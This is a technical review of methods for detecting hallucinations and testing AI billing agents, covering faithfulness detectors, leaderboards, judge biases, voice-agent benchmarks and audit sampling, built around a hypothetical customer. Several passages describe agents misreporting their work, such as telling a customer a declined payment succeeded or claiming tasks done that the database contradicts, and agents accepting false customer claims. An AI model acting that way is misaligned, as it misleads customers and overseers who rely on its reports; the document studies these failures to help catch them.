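Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024) reported an early test on real customer conversations in *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*. They took about 50 conversations from each of four companies: a bank, a credit union, a broadband provider and a cryptocurrency software firm. Three annotators labelled the sentences that language models had written.

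The RAGHalu detector used two small classifiers. The first removed sentences with nothing to check, such as "we can look into that for you", so that small talk couldn't inflate the score. The second decided whether the company's help articles supported each remaining sentence. The second classifier had an average F1 of 0.93 at finding unsupported sentences, compared with 0.83 for GPT-3.5 with a prompt and 0.80 for Vectara's detector.

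RAGHalu had an advantage because it was trained on other conversations from the same four companies. The test set was small, with only about 95 unsupported sentences, and GPT-3.5 is long obsolete. The result is mostly of historical interest, but it showed that a little data from a company's own conversations could make a small model competitive.

The study checked sentences against help articles, not account records, but its invented example still contains a binding error. The article gives 5.5% as a typical rate for a 30-year mortgage, and the assistant offers it to a customer who wants a car loan.

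### FinGround and recalculation

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) combines a trained detector with some methods from rule-based checking. It splits an answer about a company's finances into claims and sorts them into six types so that each type gets a suitable test.

| Claim type | Billing example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | "You used 612 kWh" | Match the value, unit, period and owner to a table cell |
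| Temporal | "You paid August's bill on 12 September" | Extract and compare the dates |
| Entity and attribute | "Account 4472 is your workshop" | Match the name to its role |
| Comparative | "You used more than in August" | Recalculate the comparison |
| Regulatory | "The tariff sets a 5% tax" | Look up the rule |
| Computational | "Your bill rose by 18.5%" | Work out the formula and recalculate |

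For computational claims, software picks one of 47 formula templates, fetches the inputs from the tables and repeats the calculation. It accepts differences of up to 0.5%, an even looser tolerance than FinVerify's. An error of up to $1.04 would therefore pass on the $208.29 that Ms Lopez owes in total.

Guo and colleagues tested this on 1,200 answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Here precision is the share of flagged claims that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong claims that the detector flagged.

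| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 78.9% | 73.8% | 76.3% |
| FActScore | 74.2% | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| FinGround | 92.7% | 90.2% | 91.4% |

Three financial experts independently labelled 200 of the answers, and FinGround's F1 against their labels was 90.8%. Its training labels came from GPT-4o, so this agreement indicates that it hadn't merely learned to copy GPT-4o's judgements.

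The comparison still overstates FinGround's advantage, because FinGround was trained on 3,200 financial examples, while HHEM was an early version of a general detector. Adjusting HHEM's threshold on 500 financial examples and giving it FinGround's retrieval raised its F1 to 81.7%. Guo and colleagues project that equal amounts of data would leave a gap of five to eight points between FinGround and the adapted detectors, but they didn't run that experiment.

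FinGround's advantage was largest on computational claims, where its F1 was 90.2% compared with 58.4% for FActScore. General entailment models failed on ratios and margins even when they had the right passage, which is good evidence that more retrieval wouldn't have helped them.

FinGround was weaker on small errors, and its recall fell to 71.4% on 50 claims whose values were wrong by 5% or less. For Ms Lopez's September bill, that range is $103.54 to $114.44, which includes the miscopied $108.89. A rule-based comparison with the field would always catch that error.

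Words such as "approximately" and "roughly" caused about half of the false alarms. A billing system can avoid many of these false alarms by preventing the writing model from rounding amounts.

The evidence is limited because the models tested are old. F1 dropped to about 88% when Guo and colleagues tried the detector on answers by Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models write differently from these and make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so the detector would need new tests on their text.

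### Finding planted errors

Another way to test a judge is to plant errors in correct documents and see whether it finds them. *FinVerBench* did this with the financial statements of 43 large American companies. Fourteen language models checked the 43 original statements and 62 copies with one altered figure each.

Seven of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every statement as wrong. They caught all 62 errors, but their accuracy was only 59% because they also flagged the 43 clean statements. Two more models flagged 41 of those 43. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, made no mistakes.

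The prompt probably caused much of this. It listed sums for the models to check, but the statements left out some of the items those sums needed. Cisco's statement listed cash, receivables and inventory totaling $18.2 billion, and total current assets of $35.0 billion. GPT-4.1 reported an error, but the difference was in assets that the statement didn't list. *FinVerBench* therefore warns against reading the results as a ranking of models.

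A billing judge could make the same mistake. If it received only the September invoice, it might reject a correct message asking Ms Lopez for $143.99, because the invoice doesn't show where the extra $35.00 came from. Without the ledger, a judge can also accept a message that wrongly says "nothing overdue".

Even Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was partly due to how the errors were formatted. Changing a figure by 0.5% could produce $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, so the decimals revealed the error. When the altered figures were rounded like the rest, the model's recall fell from 100% to 79%, still without false alarms. Tests with planted billing errors should therefore use believable values, such as last month's total in place of this month's.

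*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 973 mostly Chinese financial documents containing 4,123 planted errors. Each model had to identify both the faulty sentence and the type of error. The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 of 48.3%, compared with 63.6% for people.

On errors that required reasoning, such as a growth figure that contradicted a later table, GPT-4o found 57% and people found 44%. But only 28% of the errors GPT-4o reported were real, compared with 85% of those people reported. GPT-4o may have had an advantage, since it generated the errors before experts screened them.

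The models in this test are much older than those in *FinVerBench*, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. The documents were also far longer than a bill explanation, and scores fell steeply with length. The imbalance between finding errors and raising false alarms is more relevant than the scores because it appears in both studies. A company that measures only how many errors its judge catches could choose a judge that flags everything.

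### Current results on RAGTruth

RAGTruth is still a standard test for detectors, but its original labels missed most of the errors. When annotators relabelled 408 of its examples, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Under the original labels, correctly flagging one of the unmarked errors would have counted as a false positive.

Yu and colleagues then relabelled all 2,675 test examples and compared several detectors, including their own, RT4CHART. In RT4CHART, a language model splits an answer into claims, checks each claim against overlapping pieces of the source, and checks it again against the full source. The full check matters when the evidence is spread out. For example, checking the $143.99 that Ms Lopez owes on her home account requires both the invoice and the ledger.

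| Detector | Precision, full test set | Recall, full test set | Recall, 408 relabelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 90.7% | 54.5% | 23.3% |
| Vectara's detector | 89.4% | 60.8% | 26.9% |
| RT4CHART | 78.1% | 92.0% | 71.8% |

The trained detectors were usually right when they flagged an answer, but they missed a large share of the bad answers. A company using either one alone as a final check would let many errors through.

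RT4CHART's lead on the full set may be somewhat overstated. A language model chose which of the old labels to review, and two of RT4CHART's authors decided those cases, so the new labels may favor their kind of detector. RT4CHART also led on the 408 examples, whose labels its authors didn't create. Its results also depended on the language model it used. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 raised recall on the full set to 99.2% but lowered precision to 66.3%.

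RAGTruth's data-to-text task, in which models write prose from structured data, is its closest to billing. RT4CHART scored an F1 of 92.7% on this task, compared with 80.6% on questions and 74.0% on summaries. This is encouraging, but F1 tends to rise when more of the answers are faulty, so scores on different tasks aren't strictly comparable. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* left out the data-to-text task because its input isn't ordinary text. A detector can therefore have a good published score on RAGTruth without being tested on structured records.

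### FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard

Two public leaderboards rank language models by how faithfully they write from documents. One is FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched with 1,719 examples, each containing instructions, a document and a request. Judges first reject answers that don't properly address the request, because a model could otherwise score well by saying very little. They then check whether the document supports the remaining answers.

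Google DeepMind (2025) published results for an updated version that December. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports the highest score for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9% and GPT-5 at 69.6%. These models are now well behind the leading ones. An answer could fail by being unfaithful or by not addressing the request, so the remaining 26% to 30% isn't a rate of unfaithful answers.

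Vectara's leaderboard uses a simpler task, summarising articles. Vectara's own detector estimates how often each model's summaries contain something unsupported. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that Vectara has tracked these rates since 2023. By 2025, the top models' rates were close together. Vectara replaced the articles with a harder set. The new set has over 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, and includes texts on law, medicine and finance, according to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*.

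CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), a software vendor's copy of the figures from May, lists 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The small Haiku had a lower rate than the much more capable Opus, possibly because a longer or more interpretive summary gives the detector more to flag. The detector also misses errors and raises false alarms, so the uncorrected figures aren't true error rates.

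A model that often adds facts to an article will probably also add them to an explanation of a bill, so a very poor score is a reason to choose another model. Small differences among the highest scores are much less useful.

Summarizing an article differs from writing a customer message from a record. An article normally states its facts in sentences, while a record holds fields whose meaning depends on an account, a month and a unit. A summary rarely requires the writer to add up three debts or split an increase between usage and price, and it can leave out most of the article without losing points. The leaderboards also supply the right document, so they don't test whether a system can fetch the ledger.

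Detectors also seem to do better on prose. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) tested one on answers based on documents, code and the output of software tools, the last of which is closer than prose to what a billing query returns. The detector's F1 for marking the faulty words was 0.689 overall but 0.602 on answers by coding agents. LettuceDetect's F1 fell further, from 0.642 to 0.508. A company that moves a detector from articles to account data should expect a similar drop and measure it on its own messages.

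### Guessing without sources

Some widely quoted "hallucination rates" do not measure faithfulness to supplied documents. In AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, models answer factual questions without any documents. The test penalises wrong answers, and The Decoder reports that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero.

Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it fails to answer correctly:

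rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59% gets about 12 wrong and declines the other eight.

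VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling* distinguishes faithfulness to supplied data from factual knowledge of the world. *The FACTS Leaderboard* measures both. Its "parametric" test covers what models retain from training.

| Model | Writing from a supplied document | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
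| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally good at writing from a document, although one had memorized far more than the other. The amount a model has memorized is therefore a poor basis for choosing one for billing.

A model's tendency to guess still matters when a record is missing, though checking for required fields in code is a safer guard than relying on a low guessing score. AA-Omniscience is little guide to errors the model makes when the invoice is present, such as taking $91.98 from the wrong month.

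### How closely judges agree with people

The metrics need testing against human labels. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts and Ragas, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, scored the same 50 answers. The experts' scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and above 0.77 with the judge's.

That is good enough to compare systems, but less reassuring for a single message. The experts were within 0.2 of each other on 96% of answers, while the judge was that close to the experts on 86%. In a message with seven claims, each claim is worth 0.14, so a gap of more than 0.2 means a disagreement over at least two claims.

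Averages can also make a judge look better than it is. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three people rated the faithfulness of 100 replies from a working RAG system on a scale of 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 4.78, and those of the judge, Qwen3-32B, averaged 4.82. The judge's rating of each reply differed from people's by 0.18 on average, but a program that always gave a 5 would have been off by only 0.22. The judge's rank correlation with people was 0.59, so it picked up some real differences, but the sample had too few unfaithful replies to show how well it would find them.

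Human labels have limits too. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) labelled each sentence by majority vote, and suggests that long source documents made labelling especially hard for its annotators. Bills should be easier to label because their source records are short, provided that the annotators receive all of those records.

### Judge biases and remedies

When a judge compares two texts, their order can decide the result. In Gupta's test of credit-card explanations, swapping the texts changed GPT-4o's choice in 66% of pairs. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count only consistent choices. For bills, it is simpler to check each message against the record than to compare texts.

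An answer's length can affect a judge's faithfulness score as much as its content does. In one of Caillaut and colleagues' examples, the question was how much cash a company's operations had generated in 2023. The document gave two figures, $5,641 and $9,108, but nothing in it linked either to 2023. One model answered "$5,641", which matched the expected answer, and the judge gave it 0.20 for faithfulness. Another wrote a full sentence with $9,108 and got 1.00. The document supported both answers equally, so they deserved the same score.

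This may also explain why the judge in the same study rated the models' answers as more faithful than the reference answers in the test data. Caillaut and colleagues concluded that the references were poor, but if some were as short as "$5,641 million", the judge may have marked them down for brevity.

One remedy is to turn a short answer into a complete claim before judging it. "$108.99" becomes "The total for account 4471 in September 2026 is $108.99", which also ties the amount to a specific account and month. An engineer can test for the bias by sending the judge long and short versions of the same facts and comparing the scores.

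A judge may also favor models from its own family. According to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the original FACTS Grounding used three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for this reason. Averaging their scores reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If one judge gives its own family six extra points, that family's average still rises by two, while a model whose developer has no judge on the panel gains nothing. A company that uses a single model to write its messages can avoid most of the problem by choosing a judge from another developer.

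Several judges help only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each independently wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they are all wrong for the same reason, such as a missing ledger, the majority is wrong as often as one judge. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses judges from three families and measures how often they agree, but agreement alone can't rule out a shared mistake.

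Better questions help as well. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a detector ranked a random bad RAGTruth answer as more suspicious than a random good one 88.0% of the time when the question was about faithfulness, and 78.8% of the time when it was generic. Zimmerman and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did significantly better when it judged one sentence at a time. Yu and colleagues compared RT4CHART, which splits the answer into claims, with a single prompt to the same model, GPT-4o mini. Splitting raised F1 from 72.7% to 77.6% for whole answers, and from 8.1% to 40.4% for marking the faulty words.

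For Ms Lopez's bill, code can check the $91.98, and the judge, given the full record, can answer two narrow questions: "Does the reply give higher use as the only reason for the increase?" and "Does it state or imply that nothing is overdue?" These are better questions than "Is this reply faithful?"

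## Testing whole conversations about bills

The checks described so far compare one reply with one set of records. Records can change during a phone call or a long chat, so a reply can match everything the software has fetched and still mislead the customer.

Suppose Ms Lopez phones on 6 October and asks what she owes on her home account. The company's voice agent correctly answers $143.99. After that, the call could go wrong in at least three ways:

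- She pays the $35.00 instalment by card and asks how much is left. The agent repeats the $143.99 it fetched a minute earlier, although she now owes $108.99.
- Her bank declines the card, but the agent tells her the payment went through. She doesn't try again, and the instalment stays overdue.
- She asks whether the September bill is then all she owes the company. The agent has looked up only the home account, so it says yes and leaves out the $64.30 for her workshop.

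A checker that used the records from the start of the call would approve the first reply. To catch the second error, the checker needs the result of the payment function, because neither invoice shows whether a payment on 6 October succeeded. The third error is another missing ledger, but here the list of required fields has to change during the call, because the workshop account didn't matter when she asked only about her home.

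The software should therefore fetch the records again after every change and check for required fields at every question. It should allow the message "Your payment has gone through" only after the payment function returns success.

Developers test whether all of this works together by running entire conversations with a simulated customer, then inspecting both the transcript and the accounts. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test that grades agents on the records they leave behind rather than on what they say. A billing test needs to grade both, because Ms Lopez acts on what the agent tells her.

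### VAmoS Energy

VAmoS Energy, which Meyer and colleagues ran in September 2026, is the closest published test to a call like Ms Lopez's. In each of its 100 tasks, a caller makes two to four requests about a household electricity account. The agent has sixteen functions for jobs such as explaining bills, taking payments, setting up payment plans and changing billing preferences. Invoices are in a copy of the Stripe billing service and payment plans are in a separate loan system, much like Ms Lopez's two ledgers. Every call starts with a fresh copy of both systems.

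A Gemini voice model plays the caller, who may be calm or angry, with a quiet background, street noise, café chatter or a television. A call counts as complete only if it passes three checks:

- The agent disclosed nothing and used no account function before verifying the caller.
- It made exactly the right account changes, in the right order.
- It met the task's other requirements, such as quoting the right amount or confirming an email address.

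For example, a caller may ask whether paperless billing is on and then ask to enable it. The agent has to report the current setting, read the email address aloud, wait for the caller to confirm it, and only then make the change. A language model grades the call from the transcript and the log of function results.

Fourteen voice systems attempted each task three times. Meyer and colleagues counted 3,798 of the 4,200 calls. Completion rates ranged from 17.3% to 44.7%, with Grok Voice highest, followed by Gemini 3.8 Live at 40.1% and OpenAI's GPT-Live at 39.2%, but the margins of error overlap.

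| Calls, all systems together | Completed |
|---|---|
| Two requests | 56.3% |
| Three requests | 34.9% |
| Four requests | 23.8% |
| Quiet background | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

Completion rates should fall somewhat as the number of requests rises. If each request independently succeeded 75% of the time, agents would complete 56% of calls with two requests, 42% with three and 32% with four. The actual rates fell faster, possibly because the longer calls also contained different requests. Agents sometimes missed an action the caller had confirmed because the caller had already moved on to the next request.

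The agent passed the identity check on 99.0% of the calls that received a verdict, although it could also pass by disclosing nothing if it never verified the caller. It made the required account changes correctly on only 54.8%. Judging from the totals, in roughly another quarter of calls the agent changed the accounts correctly but failed on something else, nearly always something it had to say or confirm.

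### Speech failures and false statements

Many of these failures were not faithfulness failures. When a television was on, agents treated the broadcast as the caller's speech, answered it, or cut off their own replies. Checking replies against the record would not fix this, though better noise filtering could fix much of it. Six of the systems used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, but their completion rates ranged from 17.3% to 36.4%, so the software around the model matters a great deal.

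Noise can't explain all the failures, because 61.3% of the quiet calls failed too. But an agent can fail a quiet call without saying anything false about the record, for example by mishearing a name, forgetting to ask for confirmation, or truthfully saying that it couldn't make a change. The published rates don't separate these failures from wrong figures, so VAmoS Energy provides no rate of false statements. A company could get closer to one by running the same tasks as text chats, where speech can't cause errors.

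All fourteen systems failed the same three tasks, which closely resemble Ms Lopez's case. In each, a payment plan instalment was overdue, but the account function returned a misleading zero because it covers only bills. The agents repeated the zero without checking the plan, although they had a function for looking it up. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they have no successful run to prove the tasks can be solved.

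The function needs to be fixed, because a checker relying on the same zero would approve the answer. The function could return `overdue_bills` and `overdue_instalments` as separate fields so that a model can't confuse the two.

The completion rates do not represent ordinary calls, because Meyer and colleagues built 2,008 combinations of requests and selected 100 that they expected to be difficult. In development, their reference agent handled 94 of 112 single requests. The team also connected the fourteen systems themselves, so a vendor's own engineers might get better results.

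All of the authors work for Veris AI, which sells this kind of testing and so benefits if voice agents appear to need it. But they publish a lot of detail that helps readers judge the results. They excluded 402 calls, mostly because the simulated caller had departed from its script, and this raised overall completion only from 27.2% to 29.1%. An audit of 228 calls found 44 good calls that the grader had failed and one bad call that it had passed. Much of the audit targeted suspicious verdicts, so these counts aren't an error rate, but they suggest that the remaining mistakes make the systems look worse than they are.

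### Success in every attempt

A language model can handle the same request correctly one day and wrongly the next. One measure of this is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks:

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ_t p_t^k

Here *T* is the number of tasks and *p_t* is the chance of success on one attempt at task *t*. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, then pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. So if four customers ask this agent the same question, the chance that at least one gets a wrong result is about one in three.

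Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose a second agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^4 is 90% instead of 66%. Raising the average to the power *k* is correct only when all tasks are equally hard. Otherwise it gives too low a figure, often far too low:

| Agent and test | One attempt | *k* | If all tasks were equally hard | Measured pass^k |
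|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, banking test | 37.4% | 4 | 2.0% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, ThinkingBox | 66.5% | 20 | 0.03% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3, ThinkingBox | 57.4% | 20 | 0.0015% | 17.6% |

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026), the source of the ThinkingBox figures, covers 507 business tasks in areas such as retail, insurance and banking. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 were 9 points apart on one attempt but 30 points apart across 20 attempts. Many of the failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the data, so the failure was not visible in the final reply or the individual function calls.

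*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from success. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64, while one that always fails on a tenth of the tasks and always succeeds on the rest scores 1. Across 15 models, overall reliability, which also covered things like coping with reworded requests, improved much less than accuracy.

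Consistent failures are easier to deal with before launch. If an agent always misses overdue instalments, testing it with one customer who has one will expose the problem, and the company can send such calls to a person. If the test includes no such customer, everyone in that position will get the wrong answer after launch, and pass^k can still be high.

### Finding the rules during a conversation

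The measure comes from τ-bench, a benchmark released in June 2024 by Sierra, which sells customer service agents. In it, a model plays a customer with a request, and the agent has to follow a company's policy while using functions that change a database. Early agents based on GPT-4 succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and on about 25% when they had to succeed at the same task eight times in a row.

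Some of those failures may have come from errors in the test. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. A company that writes its own test calls should expect similar mistakes and have someone work through each expected answer by hand.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a harder test set in an invented bank. The agent has to find the rules among 698 documents while talking to the customer. Some of its functions are also mentioned only in those documents. Each of the 97 tasks needs information from an average of 18.6 documents.

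When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best result was 25.5%, by GPT-5.2, and the highest pass^4 was 13.4%. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the right documents, the best result was still only 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5. So the agents had trouble applying the rules as well as finding them.

About 23% of the failures involved inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions. When asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards. An agent could similarly assume that Ms Lopez means her home account when she says "account". In another 4%, agents believed the customer without checking. One simulated customer falsely said the bank had approved all his disputes, and many agents applied the credits. If Ms Lopez says she has already paid the instalment, the agent should check the ledger before agreeing.

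Scores have since risen. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. The stronger agents searched again when the customer mentioned something new, while the weakest searched once at the start and relied on those results throughout. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now ranks Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because in August Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a version with updated tasks and corrected grading. The firm later dropped the test from its main index, so the newest models may not have a score.

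Feedback can also raise the scores. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 stored written lessons after each attempt, including the correct actions when it had failed. Its average success over four attempts was 39.7%, compared with 24.8% without the lessons. The agent was repeating the same tasks, so part of the gain may be remembered answers. The authors' company also sells the memory system. But a utility's customers do ask the same questions repeatedly, and staff corrections could supply the lessons.

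As Tablan and colleagues explain, a task in the banking test succeeds when the final database matches the expected one. This leaves a serious gap for billing. If Ms Lopez only asks questions, the database should not change, so an agent could misstate every figure and still pass. Passing is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. VAmoS Energy covers this better because it also checks what the agent says.

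### What customer satisfaction shows

Companies often judge a service by asking customers whether they were satisfied. In VAmoS Energy, the simulated caller reported that its goal was met on 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those (54.2%) failed the checks. The caller could hear "your payment is recorded" but couldn't see whether the agent had recorded the payment, or what amount it had entered.

The caller's opinion was still somewhat informative. Of the 2,072 calls it thought successful, 45.8% passed, compared with 29.1% of all counted calls. If all 2,072 were among the counted calls, only about one in ten of the others passed. The caller's opinion was therefore a fairly good sign of failure when negative, but poor evidence of success when positive.

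These percentages come from difficult tasks and a simulated caller, so they won't carry over to real customers. But real customers can't see the company's database either. They can judge whether the agent was polite, quick and clear, and whether it addressed their question. They can sometimes catch an error about something they know, such as a payment they made yesterday. Few would notice that an agent had used August's price or had never opened the payment-plan ledger.

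Customers can be more satisfied with a wrong answer than with a correct one. Ms Lopez would probably be happier to hear "You have nothing overdue" than to hear that she is three weeks late with $35.00. A company that chose between two versions of its agent by customer ratings alone could easily pick the one that leaves out bad news. Ms Lopez might give the call five stars on 6 October and learn of the mistake only when the company cancels her plan on the 15th, after the survey has closed.

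## Auditing a live system: samples, error rates and release decisions

Customers seldom notice when a reply misstates their account, so the company has to look for these errors itself. It starts with test accounts and then moves on to messages that customers have received. The work has eight steps:

1. Build a test set with many hard cases.
2. Change one field at a time and confirm that the message changes with it.
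3. Plant known errors to measure the checker.
4. Sample live messages from each risk group.
5. Have people label the sample without seeing the checker's verdicts, and resolve their disagreements.
6. Estimate the error rate and its uncertainty.
7. Decide whether to release the system, restrict it or stop it.
8. Trace each error to its cause and send corrections to everyone affected.

### A test set of hard cases

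Most bills are easy to explain, so a random sample of accounts would mostly test easy cases. A useful test set includes far more of the accounts that cause trouble. Each row below changes one thing about Ms Lopez's case.

| Change | What the reply has to say | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| A $120.00 credit | The September bill leaves her $11.01 in credit | "You owe $11.01" |
| September's reading is an estimate | The 612 kWh may change after an actual reading | "You used 612 kWh", stated as fact |
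| She asks about both accounts | She owes $208.29 | "You owe $143.99" |
| The price rises halfway through September | The bill is $105.78, and the higher price added $3.06 | "The higher price added $6.12" |

These complications can also occur together. Four complications, each present or absent, make 16 combinations, and 30 accounts for each combination would give 480 cases. The expected answers shouldn't come from the live billing code, because any mistake in that code would also be in the answer key.

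The score on this set isn't an estimate of the live error rate. Suppose a system gets 4% of bills with a mid-month price change wrong and every other bill right. Half of the 480 cases include such a change, so it gets 2% of the test cases wrong. If only 1% of real bills include one, it gets 0.04% of live bills wrong.

### Changing one field

A reply can be right by luck, for instance if the model reads the fixed charge from August's invoice instead of September's and both are $12.00. Changing a field in the record exposes such errors. If Ms Lopez's September use goes from 612 to 640 kWh, her bill becomes $113.40. The reply should report an increase of $21.42, made up of $14.00 for use, $6.40 for the price and $1.02 for tax. The due date and the $35.00 instalment should stay the same.

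The payment-plan ledger may be the most valuable record to change. If an engineer raises the instalment there to $50.00 and the reply stays the same, the software isn't using the ledger.

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) applied it to RAG in *When Knowledge Changes*, using 28,500 altered cases, most of them from four sets of financial questions. They began with questions that the system answered correctly with the documents and incorrectly without them. Some alterations, such as typos or irrelevant sentences, should not have changed the answer. Others changed the evidence, so the system had to update its answer, acknowledge the conflict or abstain.

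The system broke these rules in 4.9% to 10.2% of cases, depending on the question set and on whether the change was to the stored documents or the retrieved text. Adding a statement that contradicted the original produced the highest failure rates, 11.5% to 27.6%. The best of four Ragas metrics was poor at finding the faults, with an F1 of 0.570, compared with at least 0.927 for the before-and-after comparison. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Ragas wasn't designed to find these faults, because it scores one answer at a time.

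Models do much better when the new value replaces the old one. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) changed the figures behind 100 financial questions and gave models the altered evidence directly. The models followed it 99.7% of the time, and 99.5% of the time when the original figures reappeared as decoys labelled with another period, unit or business segment. The greater danger for a bill therefore seems to be retrieving two conflicting records, such as an old tariff alongside the current one.

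A program that passes a test can still fail when the test data change. *BuySideFlow* (2026) took programs that AI agents had written for investment research, whose results had already passed, and re-ran them on changed data. 111 of them gave results that differed from the right answer by more than rounding.

### Planting errors to measure the checker

To measure a checker, engineers can copy messages that people have confirmed as correct and plant one error in each copy. Sensitivity is the share of altered messages that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of unaltered messages that it passes. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (2026) tests a subtle kind of planted error, in which the number stays the same but its citation is wrong. In billing, an example would be citing August's invoice for September's $12.00 fixed charge.

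Sensitivity needs a separate figure for each type of error. The automatic detector in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* missed 1.1% of the most obvious invented figures, but 46.6% of errors that it could find only by checking a number's size against the source. A single average depends on the mix of errors. If a checker catches 99% of miscopied values and 50% of unsupported causes, its sensitivity is 89% on a test with four miscopied values for every unsupported cause, but 60% on live messages with the opposite mix.

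Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than a model's own errors. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of detector tests, warns that results on artificial errors may not carry over to natural ones. *HalluPeer* (2026), which covers scientific peer review, is more encouraging. A detector trained only on planted errors found all 20 genuine ones in 1,161 reviews, but it also flagged 22.1% of the good reviews, which is about 250 false alarms. The perfect score is also uncertain, because a detector with a true sensitivity of 86% would find all 20 about one time in twenty.

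*OptArgus* (2026) uses three separate test sets: clean cases, cases with planted errors, and cases with errors that models made naturally. A billing team can build its own version of the third set by saving every real error that its reviewers find.

### Sampling and labelling live messages

Financial auditors have long used small samples to draw conclusions about large sets of records, and many of their rules also suit audits of customer messages. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the American regulator of company auditors, recommends checking every item for which the auditor can't accept the risk of sampling. The auditor can then divide the rest into groups of similar items, sample each group and project its results separately.

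For example, suppose a company sends 100,000 messages and has people check 1,000 from each of three groups.

| Group | Messages sent | Errors in 1,000 | Projected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, ordinary bill | 90,000 | 1 | 90 |
| Several debts | 8,000 | 20 | 160 |
| Estimated reading or mid-month price change | 2,000 | 50 | 100 |

The projected total is 350, or 0.35% of messages. In general, the rate is

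r = Σ_g W_g × r_g

where *W_g* is a group's share of all messages and *r_g* is its error rate. Simply pooling the samples would give 71 errors in 3,000, or 2.4%, because two-thirds of the sample came from the hardest tenth of the messages.

A sample of sent messages can't include a message that the company should have sent but didn't. In its audit sampling standard, the PCAOB likewise says that sampling an account's recorded items won't reveal the ones left out. To find missing warnings about overdue instalments, the company should sample from the payment-plan ledger and look for the message each customer should have received. Under the same standard, auditors who can't examine an item in a test of controls should count it as a failure. A message whose records have disappeared should likewise count as wrong.

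Two people should label each message separately, using every record the company holds on the account, and a third should settle disagreements. None of them should see the checker's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the automatic judge's verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it. If labellers are influenced in this way, the checker will appear more accurate than it is.

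Human labellers also miss errors, just as an auditor who reads every document can still fail to recognise a misstatement. Adding a few known errors to the labellers' work measures how often they miss one.

### What a sample can prove

If 0.5% of claims are wrong and each message contains 12 independent claims, 5.8% of messages will contain at least one error (1 − 0.995¹²). Real errors are rarely independent, because one wrong invoice can make several claims wrong at once. At the same claim error rate, the share of wrong messages could range from 0.5%, if every wrong message had all 12 claims wrong, to 6%, if each had only one. The company should therefore count wrong messages directly.

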